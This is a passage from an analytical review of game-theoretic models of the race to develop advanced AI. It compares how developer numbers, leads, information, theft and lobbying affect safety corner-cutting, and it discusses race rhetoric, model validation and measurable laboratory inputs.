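| Cimpeanu and colleagues | Unequal links: safer in a short race | – | – | – | Risk-taker: deters sooner where there are hubs | Copying neighbours: safe hubs spread safety |
| Stafford and colleagues | – | A middling lead is riskiest | – | Safer technology can raise risk | Both states or the culprit: same pattern | Best reply each period: a desperate laggard gambles |
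| Emery and colleagues | – | – | Riskier if small leads decide the race, safer if luck does | – | Everyone: riskier if the loser's system counts too | One best reply: luck weakens the urge to hurry |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | – | Safer: the leader can slow down alone | Prompt disclosure: safer | Faster safety research: safer | Both firms: more danger favours pacing | Constant revision: restraint can last |
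| Tan | – | – | – | – | Both states: its size has no effect | Choice of date: fear of coming second speeds deployment |
| Gan | Riskier | A more valuable head start: riskier | Safer if everyone publishes everything | Better safety research: safer, partly offset | All laboratories: each counts only its own share | One fixed choice: nobody can answer a cheat |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | Riskier | – | – | Safer with few firms, riskier with many | All firms: staying out gives no protection | Best reply: a credible pledge slows rivals |
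| Jensen and colleagues | – | A very large subsidy to one developer: safer | – | Dearer compute: safer or riskier | All developers: differences decide whom to subsidise | Best reply: savings can go into performance |

Most models that vary the number of developers find that adding developers increases the danger, but for different reasons. A newcomer may narrow the gap between the two most capable developers, though this depends on how capabilities are distributed. It may reduce the share of the danger that each developer counts as its own, an effect that largely goes away if every newcomer adds a danger of its own. Or it may be one more developer that could cut corners.

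Another reason appears in the long version of the repeated race, where the market has a fixed size, so each additional developer reduces everyone's share but still bears the full cost of precautions. In a market worth 4 units a round, five safe developers would each earn 0.8 and spend 1 on precautions. Han and colleagues set the market at 6 for their larger groups, which leaves each of the five a profit of 0.2. By their formula, if customers never detect unsafe development, mutual safety is then more profitable than mutual unsafe development only when the risk exceeds 33 percent for two developers and 83 percent for five. If laboratories shared the cost of safety research, much of that difference would disappear.

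The effect of a lead depends on whether a trailing developer can still win through luck or a desperate attempt. More resources and better safety methods reduce danger unless developers can use them to increase capability. Several models leave out this possibility.

Studies disagree about the effects of information partly because the word can mean knowledge of a rival's capability or knowledge of its conduct. Knowledge of capability can reveal that the race is close, which makes both sides hurry. Knowledge of conduct usually helps, because a developer can slow down without fear that its rival is secretly racing. In *Racing to Ruin*, however, faster detection could make firms with moderate trust in each other stop later.

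A shared loss restrains a developer only if the developer's own restraint reduces the chance of that loss. Restraint reduces that chance in the pacing model but not in Tan's. In Han and colleagues' long race, unsafe development becomes more common when a disaster at an unsafe developer also destroys its safe rival's earnings, because precautions no longer protect the company that takes them. If customers never detect unsafe development, always-safe play is risk-dominant above a risk of 64 percent when the loss is private and above 74 percent when it is shared.

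The assumption about how developers make decisions affects the results less than its prominence suggests. Stafford and Trager object that the evolutionary approach doesn't model actors' strategic choices. But in the short race, developers that choose strategically would also be unsafe at any risk below 66 percent, so the two methods can differ only above that level.

### One finish line and one winner

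Most of the models have a single finish line, and in many of them whoever crosses it first takes everything. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues list this as a gap in existing work, noting that open and proprietary AI models already coexist, with different specialities and prices.

In the last two rows of the first table, the dilemma shrinks by half if the runner-up in the short race gets 30 percent of the prize, and vanishes if it gets an equal share. The calculation assumes the runner-up keeps its share whatever happens to the winner. A market with room for two strong companies would therefore create much less pressure to cut corners than a race for permanent control.

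Permanent control may also require more than finishing first. *Against racing to AGI* gives the example of a developer whose system has reached level 30 on some capability scale, which might let it dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, no single step would decide the race, and a developer would have to build and keep a large lead.

The danger may also continue after the race is won. The first very capable system might behave well and a later one might not, or someone might misuse a system years after its release. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) cites a warning by Geist and Lohn (2018) that the riskiest periods will come immediately after AI makes a new capability possible. If so, there would be many dangerous periods, and developers would have several chances to learn from accidents and respond to each other. A model with one decision and one disaster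 can't represent this sequence.

### Precautions that always cost time

The safety-speed trade-off is an assumption too. In the short repeated race, the dilemma is widest when skipping precautions saves very little time. If it saves no time, the dilemma disappears, because careful and careless developers finish together and the careful one does better at any level of risk. This abrupt change occurs because whoever is ahead, even slightly, wins the whole prize.

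Precautions can also earn money, for example when customers pay more for a safer AI model. The effect of faster development on safety research is disputed. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of systems for safety work before the next one arrives. Supporters of racing reply that researchers need advanced systems to study, and that such systems could do some of the research themselves.

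Some precautions also need time outside the laboratory. Legislatures have to pass laws and governments have to negotiate agreements, and neither process speeds up much when AI development does. A model that includes only technical safety work is likely to underestimate the value of a delay.

### Players with one mind who know the risk

Nearly every model treats a state or a company as a single player with one set of preferences, but a real government's preferences can change. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, officials under President Biden restricted chip exports partly because they believed that whichever country reached AGI first would gain irreversible dominance. Under President Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction, and winning came to mean that the world would run on American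 technology. A model would need to give the United States a different prize, and probably a different value for enmity, under each president.

Giving "China" one payoff for winning a race to AGI hides a difference between its companies and its government. The heads of companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI talk about building AGI, while the government's main plan for AI doesn't mention it. American companies also disagree with each other. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips for China, while Nvidia, which sells chips, calls such controls misguided.

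The players in most models also know how dangerous their choices are. If each has to estimate the danger itself, the more optimistic one can determine how fast the race goes. In the short race, a developer gains by breaking away from a safe rival if the risk is below about 66 percent. Suppose that the true risk is 75 percent and that two developers estimate it independently, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Each has a 19 percent chance of putting the risk below 66 percent, so there is about a 35 percent chance that at least one is tempted to break away. Both would stay safe if they knew the true risk. Jensen and colleagues are among the few who let developers disagree about how hard safety is.

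### Moves the rules leave out

Most race models leave out theft, mergers and lobbying. Theft could raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on when it happens and whether the leader expects it. In the one-shot example with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk was 40 percent. If the runner-up steals enough before the race to halve the lead, the risk rises to 70 percent. If the runner-up will instead steal the winner's finished system and recover half of what it lost by coming second, enmity falls to 0.25, and a leader that expects the theft can choose complete safety. This second result doesn't count the new danger that could arise if the thief runs the system without precautions.

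Theft is a realistic possibility. *Against racing to AGI* refers to a scale with five levels of security, the highest of which would withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3. A competitor with ordinary access to a system can also copy part of its ability by training its own system on that system's answers. Gan's model of a rival country includes such spillovers, but most models assume that progress doesn't spread between developers.

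The models represent mergers mainly as a reduction in the number of teams. Lobbying is even rarer, outside tabletop games and the simulation in which language models play the companies that made them. But a political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda, according to Transformer. The models of auditors and regulators in earlier sections include the possibility that an enforcer is lazy, but not that developers help choose the government that appoints it.

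### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) warned about both an AI race and the practice of describing AI development as one. They thought this description could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely, and they looked for alternatives that would encourage collaboration. The same worry applies to race models. A paper that shows two rivals in a race both hurrying can look like proof that racing is inevitable, although the result follows from payoffs the modeller chose.

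A player's belief about its rival affects its best choice in a coordination game but not in a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier coordination game, mutual restraint earned 3, racing alone 2.5, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0, so a player should race if it thinks the chance that its rival will race is above one in three. Persuading a government that its rival is racing therefore does the most harm when both sides could otherwise have held back.

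AI companies have reasons to persuade governments that they are in a race with China. Transformer reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch". OpenAI's comments on the Trump administration's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

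The plan opened with the statement that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that this statement made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. This is only one anecdote, but it fits the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were worried about.

Whether China is racing to AGI is less certain than these critics suggest. Its five-year plan, released in March 2026, says only that the country will explore ways of developing general AI, and Transformer found no sign of the government concentrating computing power for such a project. *Against racing to AGI* also concludes that no race to AGI is under way, citing open models and researchers who still move between countries. But its account of China relies on Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-authored the forthcoming paper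 behind the Transformer article, so the two sources are not independent. Public documents also would not reveal a secret programme. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which looks like a race between companies whatever the two governments intend.

In the journal version of their paper, Han and colleagues argue that if companies already believe they are racing, researchers need to study what follows, even if the belief is wrong. They cite the Thomas theorem, a principle from sociology that situations people believe to be real have real consequences. In the earlier version, they say that rhetoric about how close AGI is may strongly affect the outcome, but they leave this for future work.

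In the model, when the risk is 50 percent, unsafe development spreads if the finish is 100 rounds away, but always-safe development spreads if it is 100,000 rounds away. Developers in the long race who believe they are in the short one will therefore skip precautions for no good reason. This supports the modellers' decision to study races, but they should still say which of their payoffs make restraint impossible, since readers outside the field are unlikely to work that out themselves.

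### Which checks modellers have done

Researchers who build agent-based models in other fields have developed standards for judging them, including one for documentation. Many ecologists and social scientists use ODD, a protocol that Volker Grimm and colleagues introduced in 2006. It sets a fixed order for describing a model's purpose, parts and rules so that someone else can rebuild the model.

The better-known race models are small enough to rebuild without such a protocol. Han and colleagues print their full payoff matrix and derive their thresholds in a supplement, and Cimpeanu and colleagues list the values they used for every parameter. Some race papers still contain errors in their formulas, which published code would make easier to find. Documentation matters more for simulations with budgets, learning rates and language models, because nobody can check such simulations by hand.

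Another standard is sensitivity analysis, which measures how much the results change with the inputs. Han and colleagues varied the strength of imitation from 0.01 to 1 and found the same overall pattern. They also let customers avoid a developer for many rounds after catching it, which made no difference in the short race. Cimpeanu and colleagues tested 17 speeds and 21 levels of risk, but kept the prize, the market and the cost of precautions at one value each. Gan repeated his analysis with a lower risk of catastrophe and reported the cases where his calibration failed.

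These checks change one or two inputs at a time. A global sensitivity analysis changes all the inputs together and estimates how much of the variation in the results each input causes, alone and in combination with others. RAND's Monte Carlo runs come closest to this.

Even a global analysis can miss the assumptions that matter most, because it varies a model's numbers but not its structure. Cimpeanu and colleagues used speeds from 1 to 5 and risks from 0 to 100 percent. If every combination in those ranges has equal weight and the prize is the only income, the fully connected short race divides up as follows.

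| Developers count | Innovation zone | Dilemma zone | Compliance zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per round | 60% | 27% | 13% |
| Income per race | 0% | 67% | 33% |

A modeller who varied only speed and risk under the first rule could conclude that regulation is needed in about a quarter of cases. Under the second rule, it is needed in two thirds. Varying speed and risk alone would not reveal this difference, so modellers should also vary the rules, for instance by publishing results for a shared prize next to those for a single winner.

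Validation against data is the hardest standard to meet, and none of the race models has passed a test against the conduct of real laboratories. Fernández Domingos and Han came closest, but they studied online participants and fitted their model afterwards. Gan fitted his model to judgments. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han and colleagues propose more experiments and simulations with language models to study the AI race. Both are useful, but neither would show that a company behaves like the players in an experiment or simulation.

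### What laboratories' conduct could tell modellers

Nobody can observe a finished race to transformative AI, but some inputs are measurable now. The most useful for the repeated race is the share of development time that precautions take up. Call it f. Skipping precautions makes a developer 1/(1 − f) times as fast, so the two boundaries of the dilemma, ignoring product sales, become

f and (2 + f)/3.

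The standard speed of 1.5 implies that precautions take a third of all development time. If they took a tenth, the dilemma would run from 10 to 70 percent instead of 33 to 78 percent. Laboratories could work out the actual share from their project schedules, and an auditor could check it.

Modellers could also measure how laboratories react to each other. They could record when a company learned of a rival's release, which safety tests it still had to do, and whether it then shortened them. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to collect this data, as would the outside auditors that six companies promised in the White House Accord. If auditors start at different companies at different times, researchers could compare the companies that already have one with those that don't, although the most careful companies may well go first.

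*Against racing to AGI* cites a 2024 press report that OpenAI had not kept a commitment to give a fifth of its secured computing power to its team for controlling superintelligent AI. One case isn't enough to estimate how likely a pledge is to hold, but it is a reason to doubt any model that assumes pledges always hold.

Investment figures can help modelers set the players' resources. Transformer reports that Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But money is a rough guide to a lead, since a company with less may use it more efficiently or copy what others have found.

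Developers' behaviour is much weaker evidence about the risk of a setback or catastrophe. In the model of a short repeated race, every laboratory skipping its precautions would be consistent with any risk of a setback between 0 and 77 percent. Enmity is just as hard to infer, because a developer may hurry out of fear of its rival or because it thinks precautions are unnecessary. Modellers can use data that companies already have to narrow the range for speed, spending and reactions. They will still have to rely on judgment for the risk of catastrophe, so they should report results across the full range of informed estimates.
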